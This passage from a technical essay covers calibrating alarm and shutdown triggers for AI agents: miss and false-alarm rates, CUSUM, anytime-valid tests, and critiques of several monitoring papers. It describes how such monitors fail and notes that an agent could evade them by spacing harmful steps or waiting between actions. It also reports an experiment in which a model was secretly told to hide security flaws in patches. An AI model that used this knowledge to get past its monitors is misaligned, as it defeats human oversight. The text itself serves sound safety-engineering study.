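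A set of 59 runs can also lack the one that matters most. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes an imaginary device in which about one state in a hundred seriously exceeds a safety limit. By the formula above, 59 random samples have a 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%, chance of missing every such state. Likewise, if one dangerous run in a hundred uses a particular method of attack, a calibration set of 59 will more often than not contain no example of it.

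The same mathematics can limit either misses or false alarms, so the main obstacle to limiting misses is scarce data. Tong and colleagues give the example of cancer diagnosis, where the error to limit is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Hospitals have plenty of confirmed cases to calibrate on. Schirmer and colleagues knew of no earlier tool for monitoring AI systems that guaranteed a limit on misses, and the e-valuators can limit only false alarms.

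Schirmer and colleagues calibrated their own thresholds to limit the miss rate on the mathematics problems, and the miss rates stayed within the limits. When they set a low limit, the false-alarm rate was high, and higher for Claude than for Mistral. One possible reason is that a model with 90% accuracy provides few wrong answers to calibrate on, so the rule has to leave more room for error. Claude's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

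Some guarantees limit how often harm occurs overall but not what share of dangerous cases the trigger misses. *CORA* (2026) calibrates a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of all proposed actions, including harmless ones, are both harmful and carried out. If the company applied a 1% limit of this kind to runs of the records agent, the trigger could miss every dangerous run and still comply, because only one run in 10,000 is dangerous.

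An operator can set limits on both false alarms and misses, but there may be no threshold that meets both. For the records agent, keeping false alarms to 5% on average requires a threshold of at least 64, while keeping misses to 17% requires 41 or lower. The company has to give up one of the limits or find a better signal. When a dangerous run costs far more than a stop, it makes sense to set the limit on misses first and then check whether the company can afford the false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 100 safe runs reached a score of 41. That 20% is slightly under the 22% that the company can afford to stop if each dangerous run does $50,000 of harm, so a threshold of 41 would just about pay for itself if staff put up with the interruptions.

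## Triggers that check again and again

The records agent's scoring model rates each run many times, and every rating is another chance to stop a safe run. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance that a safe run with n checks sets off at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per check, this comes to 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty.

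Checks within a run are rarely independent, because a score that is high at one step will probably be high at the next. Gao points out that without independence, ten checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can give a run any false-alarm rate from 5% to 50%. The rate is 5% if the same runs set off every check, and 50% if each check stops a different 5% of runs. Measuring the rate per check more precisely doesn't narrow this range, so the company has to count how many runs the trigger stops.

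The earlier estimate of 100 false alarms a day assumed that the trigger stopped 1% of safe runs. If the 1% instead applied to each of ten independent checks per run, there would be about 956 false alarms a day.

The company could divide the budget by the number of checks. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check keeps the rate for ten checks at or below 1%, however the checks are related. But if the checks mostly fire on the same runs, this is much stricter than necessary, and the trigger will stop fewer dangerous runs. Calibrating on the highest score in each recorded run avoids this problem, but only if new runs are about as long as the recorded ones. With independent checks, a 5% rate per run rises to 9.75% if runs become twice as long.

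### Choosing the alarm unit

The same trigger may stop 5% of safe steps and 40% of safe runs. The *alarm unit*, the thing counted in a false-alarm rate, therefore has to be fixed before the threshold is set. Otherwise an operator can pick whichever unit makes the trigger look best.

Operators should choose the unit for counting false alarms based on what a false alarm interrupts. If the stop ends one run, they should count false alarms per run. If the agent makes up to three attempts at a job and someone is waiting for the result, counting per job is better. If the stop shuts down the whole service, they should count per month or per year. At 10,000 runs a day, a trigger that stops 0.01% of safe runs would shut the service down about once a day. Limiting this to once in 100 days requires a rate of one false alarm per million safe runs, and the operator would need about 3 million safe runs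 without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

Gao tested agents facing planted instructions and treated ten attempts at a task as one case. The results varied sharply when Gao counted fewer attempts. Only four of the single-attempt versions had enough data to set a threshold for a 5% budget.

Choosing the right unit doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate, either. Thresholds that Gao calibrated to raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases raised them in 18.7% to 20.0% of the new cases. For the main monitor, chance alone would produce a result that bad less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases probably differed from the calibration cases.

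### CUSUM

A trigger that considers each check separately can miss a problem that builds up slowly. A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence instead. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, uses a simple version for AI agents:

g = max(0, g + e − 0.10)

Here g is the running total, and e is 1 if the latest step produced an error and 0 otherwise. Each error adds 0.90 to g and each clean step subtracts 0.10, but g never falls below zero. The trigger fires when g reaches 1.0.

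One error raises the total from 0 to 0.90, which isn't enough to fire the trigger. A second error fires it if at most eight clean steps come between the two, since 0.90 − 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.00. After nine clean steps, the total is back to zero and the first error no longer counts.

The 0.10 is the error rate the operator tolerates. The total tends to fall when the agent's error rate is below this and rise when it is above. The threshold of 1.0 makes the trigger very sensitive. If errors are independent, an agent with a 10% error rate will set it off about every 26 steps, and even one with a 5% error rate will set it off about every 74. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

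Any agent that sometimes makes errors will eventually set off a CUSUM, so engineers usually state the average time between false alarms instead of a percentage. If the company wants to limit the share of safe runs that set off a false alarm, it can record the highest total the CUSUM reaches in each safe run and use those totals to set the threshold.

A CUSUM can also keep a total across runs, which would help with the agent that damaged 45 records in each of a hundred runs. Suppose that after each run the gateway adds the number of records changed to the total and subtracts 10, and the trigger fires when the total reaches 500. Each bad run adds 35, so the trigger fires on the fifteenth, after 675 damaged records instead of 4,500. The legitimate job of 400 address updates adds 390, which is not enough by itself to fire the trigger. But if hundreds of ordinary runs came between the bad ones,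 each ordinary run would subtract a little and the total would never build up. The company would need a separate total for each customer or each source of instructions.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every reading makes false alarms accumulate again. Li (2026) studied this in *Who Drifted* with AI judges, models that score another system's output. A common way to detect a change in a judge is to compare its recent scores with human scores each time a new score arrives, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. This method raised false alarms in 75% of the sequences without a change. In the sequences with a change, 16 of the method's 60 detections came before the change happened.

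An *anytime-valid* test keeps the chance of a false alarm within a set limit, however often someone checks the results. Suppose a healthy agent makes errors on at most 10% of steps, and the company wants to detect a faulty agent that makes them on 30%. The test keeps a score of the evidence that the agent is faulty, starting at 1. Each error multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3, because the faulty agent is three times as likely to make one. Each step without an error multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9.

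If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

so the gambler expects to break even. At any lower rate, the gambler expects to lose. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. An alarm at 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5% of healthy runs, no matter how long they last.

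Three errors in a row fire it, because 3³ = 27. The table follows the test and the CUSUM through one run.

| Step | Result | CUSUM (fires at 1.0) | Evidence (fires at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Clean | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Error | 1.6, fires | 5.4 |
| 5 | Clean | | 4.2 |
| 6 | Error | | 12.7 |
| 7 | Error | | 38.1, fires |

The steps don't have to be independent, but the chance of an error at each step must be at most 10%, given everything that happened before it. A healthy coding agent may break this condition. If one missing file makes its next four commands fail, the test can exceed its limit on false alarms. The company could count those four failures as one error.

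The limit can also fail if the test has to estimate its multipliers, as happened with the anytime version of *E-valuator* (2025).

For the records agent, a false-alarm rate of 5% of runs could mean 500 false alarms a day, so the company would need a smaller false-alarm budget. The alarm level is 1 divided by that budget. The last column assumes that errors are independent and occur at a 30% rate from the first step.

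| False-alarm budget per run | Alarm level | Errors in a row to fire | Average steps to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 3 | 20 to 27 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 30 to 37 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9 | 60 to 67 |

A budget 500 times smaller makes the alarm only about three times slower, because each error multiplies the evidence. This trade-off is much better than with most triggers, but only if the condition on errors holds.

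The test's main weakness is that earlier good behaviour offsets later errors. After 40 clean steps, the evidence has shrunk to about 0.00004, and the agent would have to make 12 errors in a row to fire the trigger. The CUSUM would still fire after two errors in a row, because its total can't fall below zero. A plain anytime-valid test therefore works best if a run is bad from the start, and may respond too slowly if an agent goes wrong halfway through.

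Li uses an anytime-valid test to detect changes in the judge. People label a fixed set of examples, and the judge keeps rescoring them while it does its normal work. Since the examples never change, only a change in the judge can alter their scores. The test detected an unannounced switch to a new model version in all 60 trials. The company could check the same way whether an update has shifted its scoring model's risk scores.

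### A stop for a robot arm

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) connected an anytime-valid test to an actual stop in a simulator. A *barrier certificate* is a function that assigns a danger value to every state of a system. The value must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and it must not rise on average as the system runs. If both conditions hold, the starting value is an upper limit on the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe. A neural network can learn such a function from data, but the learned function may be wrong, or the system may change afterwards.

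The monitor bets that the danger value is rising on average. After each step, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the danger value and λ is a stake chosen before the step. It stops betting when the value has recently been falling, so a long decline doesn't erase the accumulated evidence.

The researchers tested a simple system with a correct certificate, running it 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting points. With a 5% budget, the worst starting point had an alarm rate of 0.9%. On two systems with faulty certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting points. With a simpler monitor, which tracked the danger value in proportion to its starting level, the rate exceeded 5% from only 18% of starting points on one system and 24% on the other.

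The researchers then tested a robot arm controlled by π0.5 on three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They introduced faults that turned the arm's movements in the wrong direction or pushed its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When the alarm fired, the robot stopped moving and locked its joints.

Of 180 faulty runs, 83 were unsafe without the stop and 19 with it. The researchers got this result with an alarm level that started low and rose over the 300 steps. They set the false-alarm budget at 10%, but by their own formula the limit for this schedule is about 27% (0.1 × e^(299/300)). The table compares this schedule with the other two they tried.

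| Alarm level over the run | Limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | | 83 |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 65 |

Much of the improvement therefore came from accepting a weaker guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable with a preset schedule. If the level ever falls below 1 divided by the budget, the test is no longer guaranteed to stay within the budget in every case.

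None of the 30 runs without a fault set off an alarm under any schedule. With so few runs, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 10%.

The stop mostly failed when the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. The monitor also raised alarms when the arm would have stayed inside. In 30 runs with a push of 10 newtons, the arm never left the box, but the monitor raised 15 alarms. These alarms were correct in that the monitor tests whether the certificate still matches the robot, and it no longer did, but the monitor doesn't predict whether a run will become unsafe.

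The false-alarm limit also applies to each run separately, because the evidence restarts at 1 with each run. If an operator wants one limit to cover several runs, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing it among them. With a total limit of 5% across ten runs, each run would get 0.5%, and the alarm level would rise from 20 to 200.

### Clock time and step count

The CUSUM and the betting test count steps, whereas many other monitors use a score that fades over time. Modgil shows that a fading score can behave very differently depending on how fast the agent works. The monitor in that study gives an agent a "frustration" score that rises after setbacks and then fades with a half-life of 150 seconds. The trigger fires at every step where the score is at least 0.7.

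Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of an agent fixing software bugs and changed only the time between actions. Every run reached the threshold and stayed above it to the end when actions were one second or less apart, and none reached it when they were 150 seconds or more apart.

To check whether this was a peculiarity of the frustration score, Modgil built a much simpler accumulator with the same half-life:

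s = s × 2^(−t/150) + 0.15e

The score s is kept between 0 and 1, t is the number of seconds since the last action, and e is 1 for an error. This trigger also fires at 0.7.

With actions 60 seconds apart, the score keeps 75.8% of its value from one action to the next. If every action fails, it levels off where the 0.15 gained equals the amount lost, at

0.15 ÷ (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.62.

The trigger therefore never fires, even if the agent does nothing but fail. Nor does it fire at any interval longer than about 52 seconds. At a one-second interval, five errors in a row fire it. A score of 1 then takes 77 seconds without an error to fall below 0.7, longer than most of the recorded runs would last at that speed.

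The table shows Modgil's results for the frustration score. The last column is calculated from the formula for the simpler accumulator.

| Seconds between actions | Runs reaching 0.7 (of 20) | Median alarms per run | Error rate that holds the simple score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2% |
| 5 | 19 | 16 | 11% |
| 15 | 14 | 4 | 31% |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 60% |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | None |

If an operator calibrates a trigger on a fast agent, it could stop firing when the next model reasons for a minute between actions or when a person has to approve each action. The operator might take this as a sign that the agent had improved.

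The CUSUM fired at the same actions at all nine intervals because its formula doesn't include time. This consistency doesn't mean that its alarms were correct. The runs had error rates of 9% to 64%, so a CUSUM that tolerates 10% would have fired in most of them anyway.

Modgil's work has needed several corrections. In an earlier paper, the program had told the monitor that no time passed between actions, so the score never faded at all. Finding that mistake led to this study, whose second version corrects three more:

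- The first version said that a logging tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had recorded the time between actions. The timings really came from a simple loop around a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.
- A correlation of 0.53 between the two scores' critical intervals showed only that both depend on the number of errors in a run.
- The abstract claimed that real coding agents work fast enough to keep the alarm on. A companion paper found that a commercial agent with more capable models was slower, and that its shorter sessions never pushed the score to its maximum.

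The sample is also small. The 20 recorded runs came from one agent, and the timings came from five runs with 65 intervals in total. The median interval was 1.5 seconds and the longest was 16 seconds. These numbers are weak evidence of how often real monitors get stuck, but the arithmetic for the simple accumulator doesn't depend on them.

Counting steps isn't always better than measuring time. An agent that hangs takes no steps, so a step counter can't detect the hang, and a heartbeat has to use a clock. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) likewise notes that checking how fresh information is in physical time requires timestamps. An agent could also evade either kind of trigger, by putting nine harmless steps between harmful ones to keep the CUSUM from firing, or by waiting a minute between harmful steps to keep the fading score too low to set off the alarm.

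### Detection delay

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a problem until the alarm. The table compares the CUSUM with the betting test, assuming independent errors.

| | CUSUM at 1.0 | Betting test at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate is 30% from the start | 7 steps | 20 to 27 steps |
| Error rate rises to 30% after 40 clean steps | 7 steps | 85 to 92 steps |
| Error rate stays at 10% | False alarm about every 26 steps | At most a 5% chance of ever firing |

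The CUSUM is faster partly because it allows far more false alarms. In Li's tests on AI judges, a relative of the CUSUM called Page–Hinkley stayed within its false-alarm limit after careful calibration, which required extra recorded sequences, but it detected a real shift towards lenient scoring only 8% of the time. Cao and colleagues didn't compare their main monitor with a CUSUM, so there is little direct evidence about which is faster at the same false-alarm rate.

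A single threshold on a risk score can fire after one bad reading, and it was faster than the e-valuators in the tests by Schirmer and colleagues. But it doesn't allow for scores that normally change during a run. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that future work could calibrate a separate threshold for each step.

The company has to convert the delay from steps into harm. At 1.5 seconds per step, the betting test's 27 steps take about 40 seconds, and the agent makes about eight errors in that time. Eight errors may be acceptable if each is a failed software test, but probably not if each is a payment to a fraudster. No method that accumulates evidence could have stopped the single request that deleted PocketOS's database. The company therefore needs a limit on each action to catch sudden harm, as well as a running total to catch gradual harm. False alarms from both count towards the same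 budget.

### Separate on and off thresholds

A score that hovers around its threshold can set off an alarm, clear it and set it off again within a few steps. Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold to turn the alarm on and a lower one to turn it off. In 1938, Otto Schmitt described an electronic circuit that did this.

Modgil tested a trigger that fires when the score rises past 0.7 and can't fire again until the score has fallen below 0.5. It fired at most three times per run at every speed tested. In one live run of 32 actions, it fired once, while the ordinary trigger was on for 25 actions. But in the one run that people had labelled, its alarms matched none of the points where at least two annotators thought someone should step in. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

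A trigger that fires only once is convenient for alerts but risky for shutdowns, because if the stop order gets lost, the trigger won't send another while the score stays high. A shutdown trigger should keep repeating the order until the system confirms that it is in its safe state.

The off threshold is also a poor guide to when a halted agent can restart. Modgil's simple score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 in exactly 150 seconds when an agent is halted and doing nothing. A restart rule based on that threshold would then let the agent restart whether or not anyone had fixed the problem. By contrast, a CUSUM total stays where it is until the agent takes more steps, so someone has to reset it by hand. This is an advantage for a shutdown trigger, as long as that person first finds out why it fired.

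## When calibration formulas err on the unsafe side

A trigger that follows its formula exactly can still let a system run past the point where it should have stopped. This happened with a score that fades over time when an agent's actions were a minute apart. It can also happen when someone estimates a worst case from a sample, chooses a formula's weights by hand, applies a threshold to runs unlike the recorded ones, or assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Some of these mistakes can cause extra false alarms instead, so an operator has to work out the direction of each error before correcting it.

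### A worst case estimated from a sample

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a way for weaker AI models to restrain a stronger one. The stronger model proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing or leaving the job to a person. The weaker models, called overseers, score every option too. The *warning* for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

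usefulness − λ × warning

The number λ sets how strict the system is. When λ is zero, the overseers have no influence, and when it is high enough, the system always chooses the default. This method blocks single actions instead of halting the agent, but choosing λ is much like choosing a threshold.

Overman and Bayati prove that no harmful action can get through if

λ ≥ B/κ

where B is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the default, and κ is the weakest warning for any harmful action. The proof is sound, but an operator who takes B and κ from recorded runs will tend to set λ too low. The weakest warning in a sample is at least as strong as the weakest one overall, so the estimate of κ is either right or too high. The estimate of B is either right or too low, for the same reason. Both errors make λ smaller.

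Suppose the largest advantage in the company's records is 0.9 and the weakest warning for a harmful action is 0.6, which gives a λ of 1.5. Later the agent proposes a harmful action with the same advantage but a warning of only 0.3. Its adjusted score exceeds the default's by 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the system chooses it. Blocking it would have required a λ of 3. If a harmful action fools every overseer into scoring it exactly like the default, its warning is zero and no λ can block it.

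The company could instead divide each recorded harmful action's advantage by that action's warning and use the largest result as λ. This λ is still the maximum of a sample, so it might not block every harmful action, but the 95% confidence rule applies to it. With 59 independent harmful actions, the company could be 95% confident that this λ would block at least 95% of similar ones.

The overseers' scores also contain errors. If these total at most σ across all the overseers, Overman and Bayati show that the bound becomes B/(κ* − 2σ), where κ* is the weakest warning that error-free overseers would give. In the example, a total error of 0.1 raises λ from 3 to 0.9/(0.3 − 0.2) = 9, and at 0.15 the formula gives no safe value. A λ of 9 would also block a lot of useful work. A harmless action with an advantage of 0.5 could go ahead only if its warning was below about 0.06, compared with 0.17 at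 a λ of 3.

In practice, Overman and Bayati don't calculate λ from B/κ. They adjust it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the target rate of harmful actions, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a 5% target and an η of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen harmless actions cancel the increase from one harmful action. Nobody has to estimate κ, but λ rises only after harm has happened. During a long safe period λ keeps falling, which makes it easier for the next harmful action to get through.

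The method does guarantee a limit on the average rate of harm. After n actions, the rate is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

where λ_max is the value at which the system would always choose the default. This is another worst case that nobody knows in advance. If it is 3 and λ starts at zero, the guaranteed limit after 100 actions is 16%, well above the 5% target, and the first 11 actions could all be harmful. Starting with a higher λ reduces this early excess.

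Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each fault, and about half the time the researchers secretly instructed it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The overseers were ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the patch and four random files. The default was the least thorough patch.

| Setting | Patches with a hidden flaw | Faults fixed |
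|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration kept the actual rates close to the targets. But at the 5% target, the system accepted 15 patches with hidden security flaws and fixed only seven more faults than the default alone would have. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, and suggest combining it with monitoring individual actions.

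The method also relies on someone discovering every harmful action. If reviewers notice only half of them, the method will keep the observed rate within 5%, but the true rate may reach 10%.

### Weights chosen by hand

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose RiskGate, a program that monitors AI agents and learns which alarm thresholds work best. Its kill switch protects against the learning itself becoming unstable. RiskGate measures how much the learner's rewards vary and how often it switches between thresholds. It converts each measurement to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above its normal level. The kill switch fires when

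0.6 × reward score + 0.4 × switching score > 3

RiskGate then returns to fixed thresholds and blocks every tool that it doesn't class as safe.

Marín and Chaudhary say that because the weights add up to one, a threshold of 3 means roughly "a combined three-sigma deviation". If a signal follows a bell curve, it will be more than three standard deviations above normal in about one check in 740. But weights that add up to one don't give the combined score a standard deviation of one. If the two signals are independent, their random movements partly cancel, and the combined score has a standard deviation of only

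√(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72.

Engineers combine independent instrument errors with the same square root. A threshold of 3 is therefore about 4.2 standard deviations above normal. A healthy system would exceed it about once in 63,000 checks, about 85 times less often than it would exceed three standard deviations. These figures follow from the formula but don't appear in the paper.

If the signals are correlated, the standard deviation is √(0.52 + 0.48ρ), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is about 3.4 standard deviations above normal. Marín and Chaudhary's description is correct only if the two signals always move together.

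This kill switch raises fewer false alarms, but it also needs much stronger evidence before it fires. Suppose a fault raises both signals by an average of two standard deviations. If the signals are independent, the kill switch would fire on about 8% of checks, compared with about 41% at a threshold of 2.16, the true three-sigma value for independent signals. A fault that affects only one signal is even harder to detect, as the table shows. The last row is a simpler rule that gives each signal its own threshold.

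| Rule | Reward score needed if the other is normal | Switching score needed if the other is normal | Healthy checks per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score above 3 | 5.0 | 7.5 | About 63,000 |
| Weighted score above 2.16 | 3.6 | 5.4 | About 740 |
| Either score above 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | About 730 |

RiskGate already uses separate thresholds for another purpose. It tracks changes in an agent's transactions and in its use of tools, raises an alarm if either passes its limit, and divides the false-alarm budget between the two alarms.

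All these rates assume a bell curve, but measures of variability often produce more very high values than a bell curve would, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher. Marín and Chaudhary call the weights "design-chosen priors", recommend adjusting them for each deployment, and leave experimental testing to later work. An operator can avoid assumptions about both the bell curve and correlation by calculating the combined score for periods of healthy operation and setting the threshold from those results.

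### An average and a reward that favour running on

RiskGate also combines three safety margins into a single health index. The margins cover changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups of customers, and the stability of the learner. RiskGate extends the index's recent trend in a straight line to predict when the index will reach zero.

In a worked example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually starts blocking more of those from a minority group. At application 300, the health index is 0.76 and falling by 0.000624 per application, so it would reach zero after 0.76/0.000624 ≈ 1,218 more applications. But the gap between the groups' blocking rates is 0.156 and growing by 0.00052 per application, so it will pass its limit of 0.25 after about 181 more. The index overestimates the remaining time almost sevenfold because two healthy margins offset the failing one.

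The index can reach zero after the first limit is broken, so an operator who relied on the prediction to trigger a shutdown would act too late. Marín and Chaudhary know about this delay but describe it as "conservative in the direction of safety", which is the opposite of its effect on a shutdown trigger. RiskGate also checks each margin separately, and in the example it intervenes at application 300 because it monitors the gap between the groups directly. A trigger should use those separate checks rather than the average, which can still be shown on the dashboard.

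The rewards that RiskGate learns from have a similar problem. The learner gains 1.5 for stopping a dangerous action and 0.5 for allowing a safe one. It loses 1 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. If q is the chance that an action is dangerous, stopping it has the higher expected reward when

1.5q − 2(1 − q) > −q + 0.5(1 − q), or q > 50%.

The learner therefore does best by allowing anything that is more likely safe than dangerous. The company that uses the records agent calculated that it should stop any run with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being dangerous. To match this, the penalty for a miss would have to be about 6,200 instead of 1. Marín and Chaudhary call their rewards conservative too, on the grounds that missed fraud costs far more than a blocked legitimate payment. That is a good reason to penalise misses more heavily, but they don't do so.

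### Runs unlike the calibration set

A threshold can also become unsafe without any mistake in its formula, because the dangerous runs change. Suppose the trigger misses a share m of the kinds of dangerous run in the calibration set. If a share w of future dangerous runs are of a new kind, and the trigger misses all of those, its overall miss rate will be

(1 − w) × m + w.

If a trigger is calibrated to miss 5% of familiar dangerous runs, and 20% of dangerous runs are of a new kind that it always misses, it misses 24% of dangerous runs overall (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%). The same formula gives the overall false-alarm rate when new kinds of safe run always set off the trigger, using the calibrated false-alarm rate and the share of safe runs that are new.

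Gao measured how well thresholds carry over to new cases by auditing monitors that read an AI model's internal activity. The audit used four sets of data:

- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor had to recognise messages about high-stakes situations.
- In the LASR data, it had to predict whether the model Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request.
- In AgentDojo, it had to predict whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker.
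- In ST-WebAgentBench, it had to predict whether an agent would fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records.

The table gives the results for a monitor that combined internal activity with the visible text. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the monitor scored a case it should catch above one it should leave alone. Gao set the thresholds with the 95% confidence rule.

| Data | Ranking accuracy | Caught at 5% budget | False alarms at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | False alarms at 10% budget |
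|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 96% | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 93% | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 80% | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 87% | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had required a monitor to catch at least 80% of dangerous cases at both budgets, and none did. A second version of the monitor, which averaged the internal activity over the whole request, caught none of AgentDojo's 38 dangerous cases at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting, despite a ranking accuracy of 92%.

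At AgentDojo's 5% setting, the threshold was the second-highest of 100 safe scores, and almost none of the dangerous cases scored above it. That result alone can't show whether the dangerous cases had changed or the monitors had never separated them well from the highest-scoring safe ones. The 10% setting does show a mismatch between the safe cases used to set the thresholds and the new safe cases. Gao set the threshold for the monitor that used only internal activity at the fifth-highest of 100 safe scores, so about 5% of new safe cases should have scored above it. Instead, 14 of 75 did (18.7%), and the other two main monitors each stopped 15 of the 75 (20%).

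This mismatch caused extra false alarms, not misses. Raising the threshold in response would be dangerous, because the monitors caught only 53% to 58% of dangerous cases even with too many alarms. A change that lowered the scores of dangerous cases would cause misses immediately, and the operator could not detect this from the false-alarm rate.

The overall rates also hid differences between tasks. At the 5% setting, the monitor that read only the visible text had two false alarms, both in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. They made up 14% of the safe Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of all safe cases. The main monitors caught dangerous cases only in Slack tasks, so they gave no protection in AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks.

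Choosing a monitor by its ranking accuracy can lower detection at a given budget. In an exploratory test on the LASR data, Gao trained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates instead of ranking all cases well. Its ranking accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% budget, however, the same approach reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

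The audit has several limits. AgentDojo had only 38 dangerous cases, so a monitor that catches 7% of such cases in the long run would still catch none of them about 6% of the time. Both agent tests used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and read one layer of its internal activity. AgentDojo included only one type of attack, and Gao treated ten attempts at each task as one case, although many agents try a task only once. In the LASR data, 207 of the 969 test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the results were similar for the rest. The audit is good evidence that high ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful trigger, but it can't show how often such monitors fail in real use.

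### Bell curves and rare events

Some formulas make up for missing data by assuming that scores follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that continually estimates how much risk comes from an AI system's data, hardware and models, and summarises these estimates with Gaussian statistics. They derive results on false alarms and detection delay, and state that each result holds only under the assumptions given for it. An operator who uses such results has to check those assumptions. The hardest part to check is the curve's tail, because extreme values rarely appear in any record.

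The table shows how much the tail can matter. It gives the chance that a value falls at least k standard deviations below average for a bell curve and for the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails. The last column gives the upper limit for any distribution, which is 1/(1 + k²) by Cantelli's inequality.

| Standard deviations below average | Bell curve | Laplace | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
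| 1.64 | 5% | 4.9% | At most 27% |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 | At most 10% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 9,700 | At most 2.7% |

The bell curve and the Laplace distribution are almost identical at the 5% level, so a test of a few hundred runs might not reveal which is correct. At six standard deviations, their tail probabilities differ by a factor of about 100,000. Choosing the wrong distribution can therefore seem harmless for a 5% limit but be a serious error for a limit of one in a million.

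The direction of the error depends on whether the safe or the unsafe runs have fat-tailed scores. If a few unsafe runs have unusually low scores, the trigger will miss more of them than the formula predicts. If a few safe runs have unusually high scores, there will be extra false alarms at first, but those scores can also lead to misses later by raising the threshold when the company recalculates it. Suppose 100 safe runs have an average score of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so that a three-sigma threshold is 50. If five more safe runs each score 95, the average and the standard deviation both rise, and the new threshold is just under 80. Of the company's five recorded unsafe runs, which scored 41, 55, 67, 80 and 93, the trigger would then miss three instead of one.

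A bell curve also lets someone calculate very small miss rates from almost no data. The five unsafe runs have an average of 67.2 and a standard deviation of 20.4. For a miss rate of 5%, the formula gives a threshold of

67.2 − 1.645 × 20.4 ≈ 34,

and for a miss rate of 0.1% it gives about 4. Five runs can't support either claim. If one dangerous run in ten is a stealthy kind that scores about 10, a threshold of 34 will miss about 14.5% of dangerous runs, nearly three times the calculated rate.

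Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the formula should allow for the small sample. For 95% confidence with five runs, the multiplier in standard tables is 4.2, not 1.645. The threshold then falls below zero, so the trigger would have to stop every run. That result is appropriate, because the company doesn't have enough evidence to let any run continue based on its score.

### Confidence bounds and groups

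A confidence bound protects against an unlucky sample, but only for the error it limits. The 95% rule in Gao's audit limits false alarms, so it raises the threshold when data are scarce. On Models Under Pressure, with 69 safe cases and a 10% limit on false alarms, the rule put the threshold at the third-highest safe score. The combined monitor then raised false alarms in 2.3% of cases and caught 74% of the high-stakes messages. It might have caught more with a false-alarm rate closer to 10%. An operator most concerned about missed danger should put the confidence bound on misses, which lowers the threshold when data are scarce.

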